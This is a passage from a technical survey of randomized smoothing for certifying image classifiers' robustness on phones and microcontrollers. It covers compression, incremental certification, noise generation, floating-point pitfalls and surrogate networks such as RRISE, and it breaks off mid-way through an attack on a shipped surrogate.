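Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time, however, because ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros. To get a faster pass, the developer has to remove whole channels, which changes the network more, or use a processor that skips zeros.

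Pruning can increase certified accuracy under methods other than randomized smoothing. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) reports gains of up to 8.2% on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 24.5% with adversarial training. It certifies networks with a program that analyses their internal computation, which pruning makes easier to analyse. Randomized smoothing only counts the network's answers, so pruning improves its certificates only if it raises p_A.

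### Training a small network to imitate a large one

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The device then runs the student n times per image and counts its votes as usual. In 2022, Vaishnavi and colleagues introduced Certified Robustness Transfer, which they describe as the first method to transfer certified robustness in this way. Each training step works as follows:

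1. Take a batch of training images and add fresh Gaussian noise at the σ that the smoothed classifier will use.
2. Run the teacher and the student on the same noisy images.
3. Measure the distance between their outputs, which are lists of class probabilities.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce that distance.

If the teacher network gives the right class a high probability under noise, a student network that matches it will too. But the match is never exact, and the vote counts only the student's top class on each noisy copy, so the developer has to certify the student separately.

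The measured savings are all in training. Methods that produce large radii are slow to train with, and SmoothMix, the fastest of the three timed, takes five times as long as standard training on ResNet-110. Distilling three newer networks from one ResNet-110 teacher took 11.7 hours in total, while training them all with SmoothMix took 96.2 hours. Training the teacher took another 19 hours, so a developer who has to train it first would need about a third of the time SmoothMix takes.

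The students kept the teacher's robustness. At σ = 0.5, RegNetX_200MF reached an average certified radius of 0.739 as a student and 0.716 when trained directly, compared with 0.725 for the teacher. The student classified 51% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 37% with a radius of at least 1.0. A vision transformer gained most from distillation, with an average radius of 0.653 compared with 0.515 when trained directly.

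On a device, the saving is the difference in computation between the student and the network it replaces, which was small in these experiments. One epoch of SmoothMix training took 369 seconds for RegNetX_200MF and 456 for ResNet-110, which suggests that a pass through RegNetX_200MF takes only about a fifth less time. When Vaishnavi and colleagues paired networks of very different sizes, they used the smaller one as the teacher to shorten training.

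Distillation for a phone would do the reverse, using a large teacher and a small student. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a ResNet-20 trained directly already reaches 95% of ResNet-110's average radius, so distillation could probably recover only a few percent. It could recover more on ImageNet, where ResNet-18 reaches 82% of ResNet-50's radius. A strong teacher matters there, since a ResNet-50 distilled from a ResNet-18 reached an average radius of 0.661, close to its teacher's 0.653 and far below the 0.799 it reached when trained directly.

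Distillation can also train a student network to predict the result of the whole vote in one pass, as a later section explains. This saves far more computation, but the student's output is a prediction rather than a certificate computed from its own votes.

### Certifying every release again

Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, warn that quantization, pruning and knowledge transfer all change the model, so the original guarantees may no longer hold. The developer has to certify the new network, as after any update of the weights. Certifying 500 test images with 100,000 passes each takes 50 million passes, so comparing ten compressed versions would take 500 million.

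Incremental certification, the method of Ugare and colleagues, reuses the first network's result. Let ζ be an upper limit on the probability that the two networks give different answers on the same noisy copy. The new network can miss the top class only if the old one missed it or the two disagree, so

p_A(new) ≥ p_A(old) − ζ

and the new radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A(old) − ζ), where p_A(old) is the lower limit from the first certification. The algorithm has five steps:

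1. When certifying the original network, save the top class, the lower limit on p_A, the random seed for each noise sample and the network's answer on it.
2. If the saved limit is above a threshold near 1 (0.99 for CIFAR-10), certify the new network in the ordinary way with a smaller n.
3. Otherwise, recreate some of the noise samples from their seeds, run only the new network on them, and count how often its answer differs from the saved one.
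4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the disagreement rate, which is ζ.
5. If p_A(old) − ζ is above one half, return the saved class and the new radius. Otherwise abstain.

Each of the two estimates can fail with probability 0.001, so the certificate fails with probability at most 0.002, even though both estimates use the same noise.

Suppose 90% of an image's 100,000 votes went to the top class in the running example, which gives a lower limit of 0.897 and a radius of 0.63. The developer quantizes the network and runs 1,000 of the saved noise samples through it. If the two networks agree on all of them, ζ, the upper limit on their disagreement rate, is 0.0069 and the new radius is 0.61. Certifying the new network from scratch to the same radius would take about 8,000 passes. Reusing the votes needs fewer passes because a rate near zero takes far fewer samples to measure than one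 near 10%. If the networks disagree on more than about a dozen of the 1,000 samples, fresh votes from the new network give a larger radius.

The next table shows how much faster incremental certification reached the same average radius. Ugare and colleagues used 10,000 passes per image for the original network and between 100 and 1,000 for the changed one. They did not count the time spent on the original network.

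| Network and σ | 8-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.25× | 0.99× |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 1.77× | 1.63× | 1.39× | 1.13× |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 2.65× | 2.5× | 2.09× | 1.39× |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 1.19× | 1.19× | 1.04× | 0.87× |

The headline speed-up of 4.1 times comes from an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, with 100,000 passes for the original network. Certifying 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. In the running example, a developer should expect a speed-up of about two times.

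The method helps most when σ is large, because p_A is then further from 1 and harder to estimate directly. It requires the two networks to be very similar. With 20% of the weights pruned, ζ averaged 0.03 for ResNet-20 at σ = 0.5 and 0.09 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where certifying the pruned network from scratch was faster. A distilled student or a different architecture would probably disagree with the original far too often. The new network should use less than about 70% of the original's passes, because above that ordinary certification gives a larger radius.

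The 8-bit results may be optimistic for phones. For 8-bit networks, the average ζ was often about 0.006, which is roughly the smallest value 1,000 passes can give, so they almost never disagreed with the originals. Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally converts only fully connected layers, of which a ResNet has just one. A network with every layer run in 8 bits on an NPU would probably disagree with the original more often. In their search for low-precision networks, Yang and colleagues gained a factor of only 1.32 from incremental certification.

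All of this saves time on the developer's server, but it can't speed up certificates for a user's own photographs, because the device has no saved votes for a new image. A developer who ships several releases should compare each one with the original rather than with the previous release. Otherwise the ζ values add up and the radius shrinks every time.

### Denoisers make each pass more expensive

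Some methods for larger radii instead add computation to each pass by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise from an image, in front of the classifier. The classifier then receives cleaner images, which raises p_A, and it doesn't need noise-augmented training. Kumari and colleagues call this the state of the art for protecting already trained classifiers, and they say the denoisers need little computation. That is true compared with retraining a large classifier, but not if the device has to run the denoiser on every noisy copy.

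A classifier shrinks the image as it goes deeper, but a simple denoiser processes every layer at full resolution because it has to return a complete image. A common design has 17 layers with 64 channels each. For a 32×32 image, it needs

15 × (64 × 64 × 9) × 1,024 ≈ 566 million

multiply-accumulate operations in its 15 middle layers, and about 570 million in all. That is more than twice as many as ResNet-110 and 14 times as many as ResNet-20. At the speed of ResNet-110 on the Jetson, the denoiser would add about 2 milliseconds to each pass, so a prediction with 100 passes through ResNet-20 would take about 0.22 seconds instead of 0.02. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, can also serve as denoisers and are usually much larger.

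A denoiser can still be worth the extra computation on a server, because it can raise p_A enough to certify radii that no number of extra passes would reach. On a phone, a small network trained on noisy images is the better starting point. A developer who wants the denoiser's accuracy could run it on the server as part of the teacher and ship only a distilled student. Certified Robustness Transfer doesn't depend on how the teacher became robust, so this should work in principle, but the student would need its own certification.

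## Generating the noise and keeping low-precision arithmetic sound

Every pass in the running example needs 3,072 Gaussian numbers, or about 307 million for a certificate with 100,000 passes, so generating noise takes a larger share of each pass's running time when the network is faster. The device also rounds when it adds this noise, while the theorem assumes exact real numbers. In the worst case, this mismatch produces false certificates.

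### Making Gaussian numbers on a small processor

A random number generator produces uniformly random bits, which a separate routine turns into Gaussian numbers. The Ziggurat method, which Dahiya and colleagues call the state of the art, divides the area under the bell curve into equal pieces. Eight random bits select a piece, one bit sets the sign, and the remaining bits select a point within the piece. According to *ZMG*, a University of Toronto web page about one implementation, 253 of 256 draws need only a random integer, some bit shifts, a comparison, a table lookup and one multiplication. About one draw in 3,611 lands in the far tail and needs logarithms and exponentials.

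The older Box–Muller method is slower than Ziggurat. An undated benchmark in *The Ziggurat Method for Generating Gaussian Random Numbers* measured about 7.9 million numbers per second for Ziggurat and 2.3 million for Box–Muller. At those speeds, generating the noise for one full certificate would take 39 seconds with Ziggurat and more than two minutes with Box–Muller. A current phone is probably much faster, but Ziggurat was about 3.4 times as fast in this benchmark, which is a good reason to check which method a library uses.

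Nobody seems to have timed the generation of smoothing noise on a microcontroller. The closest measurement comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme on an Arm Cortex-M4F drew Gaussian samples in an average of 28.5 clock cycles each. Smoothing noise will take longer because it is much wider. The noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 127.5 brightness steps, while Sinha Roy, Reparaz and colleagues (2014), for example, built a hardware sampler for encryption noise with a standard deviation of 3.33. Wider noise has more possible values, so each draw needs about nine random bits instead of four.

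The table shows how much time and energy it would take to generate the noise for one pass on a 120 MHz Cortex-M4 that draws 50 mW. The last two columns compare these figures with those for the two microcontroller networks timed earlier.

| Cycles per number | Time | Energy | Compared with the network's energy on the same Cortex-M4 | Compared with the network's energy on Syntiant's Core 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
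| 28.5 | 0.7 ms | 37 µJ | 0.4% | 26% |
| 100 | 2.6 ms | 128 µJ | 1.5% | 92% |
| 300 | 7.7 ms | 384 µJ | 4.4% | 280% |

On a plain microcontroller, running the network takes so long that generating the noise adds little to the total time. On an accelerator, generating the noise can use more energy than running the network, and the coin-cell lifetimes calculated earlier for Syntiant's chip could shrink by half or more. The main processor can prepare the noise for the next pass while the accelerator runs the current one, which reduces the delay but saves no energy. Chip designers have proposed dedicated Gaussian generators for this reason.

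The bottom row assumes a cryptographic generator that takes 20 cycles per random byte, with eight bytes per number. Voráček and Hein argue that smoothing needs such a generator because α has no meaning unless the noise behaves like true randomness. Common libraries use faster generators. Dahiya and colleagues explain that PyTorch's Philox, for instance, passes a counter through a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed.

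### Fresh noise or stored noise

A device could instead read its noise from storage. At σ = 0.5, whole-number noise has a standard deviation of 127.5 steps, which is too wide for one byte per value, so each value needs two bytes.

| Passes | 32-bit floating-point noise | 16-bit integer noise |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 135 KB | 68 KB |
| 100 | 1.2 MB | 0.6 MB |
| 1,000 | 12 MB | 6 MB |
| 10,000 | 123 MB | 61 MB |
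| 100,000 | 1.2 GB | 614 MB |

The noise for 100 passes would fit in the STM32N6's 4.2 MB of memory, but it would leave less room for the network. Cutting one stored block into overlapping pieces doesn't provide valid noise for more passes, because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent passes.

Noise shipped inside the app would leak along with the weights, just like a shipped seed, and the guarantee would no longer hold. It is better for each device to generate its own noise and reuse it for every image, but an attacker who can send many queries may gradually learn which changes to an image work against that noise.

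A phone can avoid both problems by generating noise while it charges, keeping it in private storage, and deleting each block after one use. A hundred predictions a day at 100 passes each would need 61 MB of stored noise. Generating the noise in advance shortens the wait for an answer, but the energy per prediction stays the same.

Voráček and Hein point out that a developer certifying a test set can use the same 100,000 noise samples for every image. Each certificate still fails with probability at most α, although the failures on different images are no longer independent.

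### How rounding produces a false certificate

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 0.8, neighbouring numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and near 0.01 they are about 60 times closer together. When a processor adds noise of 0.01 to a pixel value of 0.8, it rounds off the last few digits of the noise. Some floating-point numbers can therefore never result from adding noise to 0.8, and a base classifier can check for them.

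Voráček and Hein built a one-line example with a single input value, at the same σ, n and α as the running example. For a chosen value a, the classifier is

F(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x in floating-point arithmetic, and 0 otherwise

In exact arithmetic, subtracting a from x and adding it back always returns x. In floating point, this also holds when x was made by adding noise to a, because that addition already removed the digits that rounding would change. If x was made by adding noise to 0, it still has all its digits, and the last ones often change.

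For the input a = 210/255, the base classifier returned class 1 on all 100,000 noisy copies, and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a radius of 1.9, the largest that 100,000 passes can certify at σ = 0.5. The input 0 is 0.82 away, well inside that radius, but the base classifier returned class 1 on only 46% of its noisy copies. The smoothed classifier therefore gives 0 the other label, so the certificate is wrong.

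The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein applied the test to all 3,072 values, with σ = 1. Each CIFAR-10 test image got a certified radius of 3.81, yet raising 512 random values by one brightness step, which moves the image a distance of less than 0.09, cut the vote from nearly 100% to at most 20%. They also constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of the first 1,000 test images, although every one has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

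The theorem breaks because it relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, and in floating-point arithmetic there can be almost none. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found a second value at most two steps away such that at least 1% of the first value's noisy results could not come from the second. If half of an image's 3,072 values are changed this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also be a copy of the changed image is about 0.99^1536, or 2 in 10 million.

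These are deliberately built classifiers, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between ordinary and exact certificates on the trained networks they tested. They worry mainly that a company could cheat by shipping an ordinary network that switches to the trick near the images of a known test set, and so pass an inspection with false radii. A developer who trains their own network faces a smaller risk, but nobody has proved that training can't produce a network sensitive to these digits. The risk is probably greater on phones that compute in 16-bit floating point, where rounding errors are around 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸.

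### Errors in the radius itself

Rounding can also affect the computed radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples that lie inside a certified radius only because a computer rounded the radius up. Their attack finds the direction to the nearest decision boundary, takes a step as long as the computed radius, and tries many floating-point neighbours of the resulting point.

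The attack should never succeed, but against random linear classifiers, for which an exact radius formula exists, it succeeded about half the time. It still succeeded about 5% of the time when the length of the change was measured with a guaranteed upper bound. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed margin, there are classifiers whose error exceeds it.

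Their results against randomized smoothing are much less convincing. They attacked a small network that separates handwritten zeros from ones, at α = 0.001.

| σ | Attack success, 100 passes | Attack success, 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these results. They suspect that Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the majority in a single vote flipped, without testing whether the margin was significant. The attack also tried up to 1,000 neighbours per image, which gave the vote many chances to flip by luck. The table supports this objection. If the altered images really changed the smoothed answer, the success rate should not fall with more passes, but it fell by a factor of four or more at every σ. Jin and colleagues list as a limitation that they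 did not examine how their success rate relates to α.

Their remedy is still worth using. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounds outward at every step, and reports the lower bound on the radius. With smoothing, the device can skip this arithmetic because the radius depends only on the vote count for a fixed n and σ. The developer can compute every possible radius in high precision, round each one down, and ship the list, which has about 450 numbers for n = 1,000.

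### Drawing noise in whole steps

Voráček and Hein's repair for the noise works on images whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. It treats rounding as part of the base classifier. Imagine adding exact Gaussian noise to the image, rounding every value to the nearest whole step, limiting it to a fixed wide range, and only then running the network. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds first, and the network now sees only whole numbers. The device can draw those numbers directly, without ever adding floating-point noise:

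1. Before release, compute the probability that exact Gaussian noise rounds to each whole number of steps. Turn the running totals of these probabilities into a table of 64-bit integers, using software that calculates to any required precision.
2. On the device, draw a random 64-bit integer for each input value and find its place in the table. That place gives the noise in whole steps.
3. Add the noise to the pixel value as integers, and limit the sum to the allowed range.
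4. If the random integer exactly equals a table entry, the noise value is ambiguous, so count that pass as a vote against the top class.

One table works for every pixel value, because adding rounded noise to a whole number gives the same result as adding the noise first and then rounding. By their bound, an ambiguous draw would occur in at most about one in 15 million certificates in the running example.

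The table in the published algorithm has about 3,600 entries and takes up 29 KB, and a binary search finds the right entry in 12 comparisons. A device can nearly halve the number of random bits by drawing 32 first and drawing the other 32 only if the first 32 don't determine the entry, which happens less than once in a million draws.

The repair barely changes accuracy. At σ = 0.5, a ResNet-110 with this noise classified 70.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 70.6% under the ordinary procedure, and both certified 50.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 33.8% at 1.0. On the one-line example, the certified radius dropped from 1.26, calculated there with a simpler bound, to 0.6. This is below the true distance of 0.82, so the certificate is no longer false.

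The extra time depends on how often the program draws the noise. The table gives the time per image on a V100 graphics card, for 100,000 passes on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.

| Procedure | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floating-point noise | 9.82 s | 8.65 s |
| Whole-step noise, each batch used for all test images before the next draw | 9.87 s | 8.67 s |
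| Whole-step noise, saved to files and reloaded for every image | 10.47 s | 12.36 s |
| Whole-step noise, drawn afresh for every image | 31.70 s | 129 s |

A server that certifies a test set can share the noise across the set without loss. The last row applies to a phone that answers one user at a time. There, generating the noise took twice as long as running the network on CIFAR-10 and 14 times as long on ImageNet. Voráček and Hein describe the extra time, 70 to 80 nanoseconds per number, as an implementation issue. A faster table search should reduce it considerably.

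An app that shrinks a camera picture to 32×32 will usually produce fractional pixel values, and should round them to whole steps before adding noise. The certificate then applies to the rounded image. To state a radius around the unrounded image, the app has to subtract the distance between the two images from the certified radius.

### Integer-only smoothing

In 2021, Lin, Lou and colleagues removed floating-point arithmetic from the whole procedure so that smoothing could run on chips that don't support it. Their method, IntRS, draws its noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number of steps k a probability proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²), with σ measured in steps.

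1. Train the network on images with discrete Gaussian noise while simulating 8-bit rounding.
2. On the device, add discrete Gaussian noise to the integer image and run the 8-bit network, first for the pilot and then for the main vote.
3. Compute the lower limit on p_A from the vote count.
4. Look up the inverse of the discrete distribution function, Φ_H⁻¹, in a stored table, and return the squared radius, which avoids a square root.

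The stated guarantee covers every whole-step change shorter than (σ/2)(Φ_H⁻¹(p_A) − Φ_H⁻¹(p_B)), which is Cohen and colleagues' formula with the discrete function in place of the continuous one. An attacker who can submit only 8-bit images can make only whole-step changes.

Voráček and Hein could not verify the proof. Φ_H⁻¹ is a step function, so two different values of p_A can give the same worst-case region. According to the proof, the probability of this region equals p_A, which can't be true for both values. The error seems to come from treating the combined noise along the direction of the attack as a single discrete Gaussian. That works for continuous Gaussian noise, which has the same distribution in every direction, but not for noise on a grid. With σ at 127.5 steps, the numerical error is probably tiny, but the method lacks a valid proof.

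The speed-up comes from the 8-bit network. On a desktop Intel i7, it was 3.5 times for CIFAR-10 and 5.4 times for a ResNet-50 on the larger photographs of the Caltech-101 dataset (29.5 seconds instead of 159.9). These times probably don't include drawing fresh noise. Drawing noise for one training batch of 256 images took more than three minutes, or over 200 microseconds per number, so Lin, Lou and colleagues drew the training noise in advance and reshuffled it. Drawing the noise for one certificate at that rate would take about 19 hours.

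In the running example, adding ordinary continuous noise and then rounding to 8 bits certified 33% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 39% for IntRS. The gap widened at σ = 1.0, where this simpler method certified 14%, IntRS 28% and the 32-bit network 33%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a developer should train with the same noise and rounding that the device will use.

The published pseudocode for the prediction procedure accepts a vote when the binomial test gives a p-value of at most 0.5. The threshold should be α.

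No newer integer-only smoothing method seems to have replaced IntRS, but Voráček and Hein's noise can replace IntRS's own noise, which is its weakest part. The device draws whole-step noise from their table, adds it in 16-bit integers, and converts the result to the network's 8-bit input by a fixed rule. The rule and the 8-bit network together form a base classifier, so the original theorem applies, and every step on the device uses integers. The two kinds of noise are almost identical at this width, so networks trained for IntRS should keep their accuracy, though a new certification run is needed to confirm this.

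An integer network can also be certified without smoothing. *Quantization-Aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* trains networks for a method that needs no noise and instead tracks the range each internal value can take.

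## Training a second network to predict the vote

A device can skip nearly all its noisy passes if a second network, called the surrogate, predicts the vote. The surrogate takes the clean image and outputs the share of votes each class would get under noise. The developer runs the votes on a server and trains the surrogate on the results. The device runs the surrogate once per image, whereas the distilled students described earlier still need n passes. If the surrogate's prediction is wrong, the radius will be wrong too, because the device doesn't run the vote that would correct it.

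### Accelerated Smoothing

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, built a surrogate for CIFAR-10:

1. For each training image, run the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies and store each class's share of the votes.
2. Train a residual network to output these shares from the clean image. The training loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two lists of probabilities lie from their average.
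3. On the device, run the prediction procedure with 100 noisy passes to get a class.
4. Run the surrogate once, and abstain if its top class is a different one.
5. Otherwise multiply the surrogate's top share by 100,000, treat the result as a vote count, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius from it.

Step 1 took 180 to 190 hours on V100 cards, while training the surrogate took 15 to 70 minutes. On the device, certification took 18 milliseconds with a ResNet-20 surrogate. The 100,000 ordinary passes took 11,462 milliseconds, or 637 times as long, though the abstract gives the speedup as nearly 600. The passes in step 3 probably take up most of the 18 milliseconds. On the Jetson with ResNet-110, the method would take about 0.09 seconds instead of 92.

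Certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was close to that of full sampling:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 passes | 42.7% | 21.9% | 8.0% | 0.524 |
| 100 passes | 30.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.275 |
| ResNet-20 surrogate | 43.1% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 0.494 |
| ResNet-110 surrogate | 41.6% | 20.1% | 5.6% | 0.483 |

These averages hide errors in both directions. The ResNet-20 surrogate underestimated the sampled radius on 26.7% of test images, by 20% on average, and overestimated it on 22.9%, by 37% on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an overestimate may still lie below the true radius, because sampling understates the true radius. But sampling with 100,000 passes recovers about 98% of the true radius on most images, so a 37% overestimate nearly always produces a false certificate.

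The Clopper–Pearson bound in step 5 accounts for chance in a real vote, not for errors in the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate outputs 0.99 for an image whose p_A is 0.90, the device reports a radius of 1.145 when the true value is 0.64. α doesn't limit the probability of this kind of error, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks mathematical support.

### RRISE and its calibration step

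RRISE, the 2026 method of Park and colleagues, subtracts a measured safety margin from the surrogate's output. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and by default the developer retrains only its last layer to match the vote shares from 10,000 noisy passes per training image. The loss is soft-label cross-entropy, −Σ p̂_k log q_k, where p̂_k is the vote share of class k and q_k is the surrogate's output for that class. This loss is linear in p̂_k, so random errors in the vote counts average out. The Jensen–Shannon loss is curved in p̂_k, so the same errors leave a bias proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of noisy passes per image.

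The developer then calibrates the surrogate on M images that it has not seen in training:

1. Run the surrogate on each image and record its top class and that class's probability, q_A.
2. Run n noisy passes of the base classifier on the image and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for the same class, with failure probability β.
3. Subtract this limit from q_A. The difference shows how far the surrogate may have overshot.
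4. Sort the M differences from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉, or zero if it is negative. This is the offset δ (here a margin, and no longer an attacker's change to the image).

γ is the share of inputs on which the overshoot may exceed δ. The device runs the surrogate once per image and returns its top class with the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ)

provided that q_A − δ is above one half. With 1,000 calibration images and γ = 0.249, δ is the 752nd smallest difference. If that is 0.02, an image with q_A = 0.99 gets a radius of 0.94 in the running example, compared with 1.16 without the offset.

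The proof comes from conformal prediction, a set of methods that turn a model's errors on held-out data into a limit on its future errors. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its difference is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson limit can fail too, with probability β. Park and colleagues' proposition adds the two:

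P(p_A ≥ q_A − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ

A corollary shows that if q_A − δ is above one half and the inequality holds, the surrogate's class gets more than half of the votes, so it is also the smoothed classifier's class. The smoothed classifier then returns that class everywhere within R.

### What the failure probability refers to

With ordinary sampling, the probability of error is at most α for each image, and the randomness comes from the noise. RRISE's failure probability, β + γ, is an average over images. The surrogate always gives the same output for the same image, so if its radius for an image is wrong, repeating the query gives the same wrong radius.

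The errors can also concentrate in the images that get a certificate. The proof limits only the share of all inputs that receive a wrong radius, although the corollary's wording suggests that a positive radius is correct with probability 1 − β − γ. If β + γ is 0.25 and a device issues a radius for half of its inputs, up to half of those radii could be wrong.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which the device no longer runs. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within the radius R, but the device runs the surrogate on an altered image, and the proof doesn't limit the surrogate's answer, even within R.

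### Results on four datasets

Park and colleagues compared RRISE with 10,000-pass sampling and with a surrogate trained as in Accelerated Smoothing, to which they added the same calibration. They trained each base classifier at a higher noise level than the one they used for smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy at radius zero, which is the share of images with a correct label and a positive certified radius.

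| Dataset | Network | σ | 10,000 passes | RRISE | Older surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MLP-Mixer-Tiny | 0.25 | 87.63% | 87.44% | 87.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.25 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 72.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.10 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 17.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-Tiny | 0.10 | 27.98% | 27.43% | 22.37% |

RRISE comes within 0.19 to 0.84 percentage points of sampling, but the reported accuracies can't all be certified accuracies. On CIFAR-100, the older surrogate needed an offset of 0.98. Subtracting that from a probability leaves at most 0.02, so no image has a positive radius and certified accuracy should be zero, but the reported figure is 17.76%. The column probably counts every correct label, whatever the radius. In that case, RRISE labels images almost as well as the vote, but the small gaps are little evidence of how good its radii are.

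Of the CIFAR-100 images that received a certificate, 51% had a radius above 0.0875 with RRISE and 73% with sampling. Park and colleagues also report that, for images just above the certification threshold, the two methods' mean radii match to two decimals. That test is weak because it includes only images whose lower limit on p_A lies between 0.5 and 0.75. At σ = 0.25, their radii all fall between 0 and 0.17, so almost any method would average about 0.08.

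Training from scratch seems to be the main reason the older surrogate collapses on the two harder datasets. The next table gives the offset δ for different training methods.

| Loss | Starting weights | Layers trained | δ, CIFAR-100 | δ, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | random | all | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Jensen–Shannon | base classifier | all | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Cross-entropy | random | all | 0.73 | 0.57 |
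| Cross-entropy | base classifier | last only (default) | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy | base classifier | all | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both surrogates that started from random weights failed because they needed an offset of at least 0.5, which rules out every certificate. The loss also matters, since the Jensen–Shannon version needed a much larger offset even when it started from the base classifier. Retraining all the layers with cross-entropy worked best. It needed almost no offset on either dataset, and 64% of its certified CIFAR-100 images had a radius above 0.0875. It is probably a better choice than the default.

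### Stricter failure probabilities

The main comparison uses β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249, for a total failure probability of 0.25 per input instead of the usual 0.001. The appendix reports how δ changes for the default version of RRISE at lower failure probabilities.

| Dataset | δ at 0.25 | δ at 0.10 | δ at 0.05 | δ at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
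| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

At 0.01, RRISE can't certify any images on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, and it certifies only small radii on CIFAR-10. Since q_A is at most 1, the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). The next table gives this limit for σ = 0.5, assuming the offsets Park and colleagues measured at σ = 0.25. The last column gives the number of unanimous noisy passes needed to certify the same radius at the same failure probability.

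| Failure probability | δ, CIFAR-10 | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 | Equivalent noisy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.03 | about 70 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 10 |

So at a failure probability of 0.01, ten noisy passes on a clear image match the surrogate's best possible result, and their guarantee holds for each image separately. On the Jetson, those ten passes take about 9 milliseconds with ResNet-110. The version with all layers retrained may do better, but Park and colleagues give its offsets only at 0.25.

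The paper reports no results at 0.001. Splitting that evenly between β and γ would require at least 1,999 calibration images. With exactly 1,999, δ would be the largest of the differences, so one badly overrated image would set the margin for every device.

### When the training pays off

Most of the computation goes into running the votes for the training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of them, so 10,000 passes each come to 500 million, and training the surrogate adds less than 0.01% to that. RRISE therefore starts to save computation over sampling with 10,000 passes per query after about as many queries as there are training images, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

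RRISE needs more queries to break even against adaptive sampling, which stops early on easy inputs. Park and colleagues report break-even after about 180,000 and 210,000 queries on CIFAR-10, and after between 165,000 and 425,000 across all four datasets. Their text presents the CIFAR-10 figures as comparisons with the adaptive schemes that have a 1% tolerance, but the arithmetic fits only the schemes with a 5% tolerance. Against the 1% schemes, RRISE would break even after about 85,000 and 69,000 queries.

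For an app, queries from all users count toward the break-even total, so a popular app could pass it within a day. The server does the heavy computation, and each phone saves time from its first query. The developer has to repeat the votes, the training and the calibration after every update to the base classifier, and needs a separate surrogate for each σ.

Fewer passes may be enough to compute the training targets. RRISE labeled 70.38% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with 500 passes per training image, compared with 70.26% with 10,000, and about the same share of images fell just above the certification threshold. At 500 passes per image, computing the votes takes 25 million passes, or about 40 minutes on a V100 at the ResNet-110 speed given earlier.

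### An attacker who holds the surrogate

The calibration argument assumes that deployed images come from the same source as the calibration images, but an attacker deliberately picks unusual ones. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, note that this kind of guarantee relies critically on that assumption. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) gives a short formal argument that the share of correct outputs can fall to zero under attack, regardless of the guaranteed level. For RRISE, at least 75% of ordinary images have an overshoot no larger than δ, but an attacker can search for images that all have a larger one.

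The surrogate is an easy target for an attacker because it is an ordinary network whose weights ship with the app. Suppose the image with p_A = 0.99 in the running example shows a cat.

1. The attacker copies the surrogate from the app and uses an ordinary gradient attack to raise its output for "dog", with a change shorter than 0.25.
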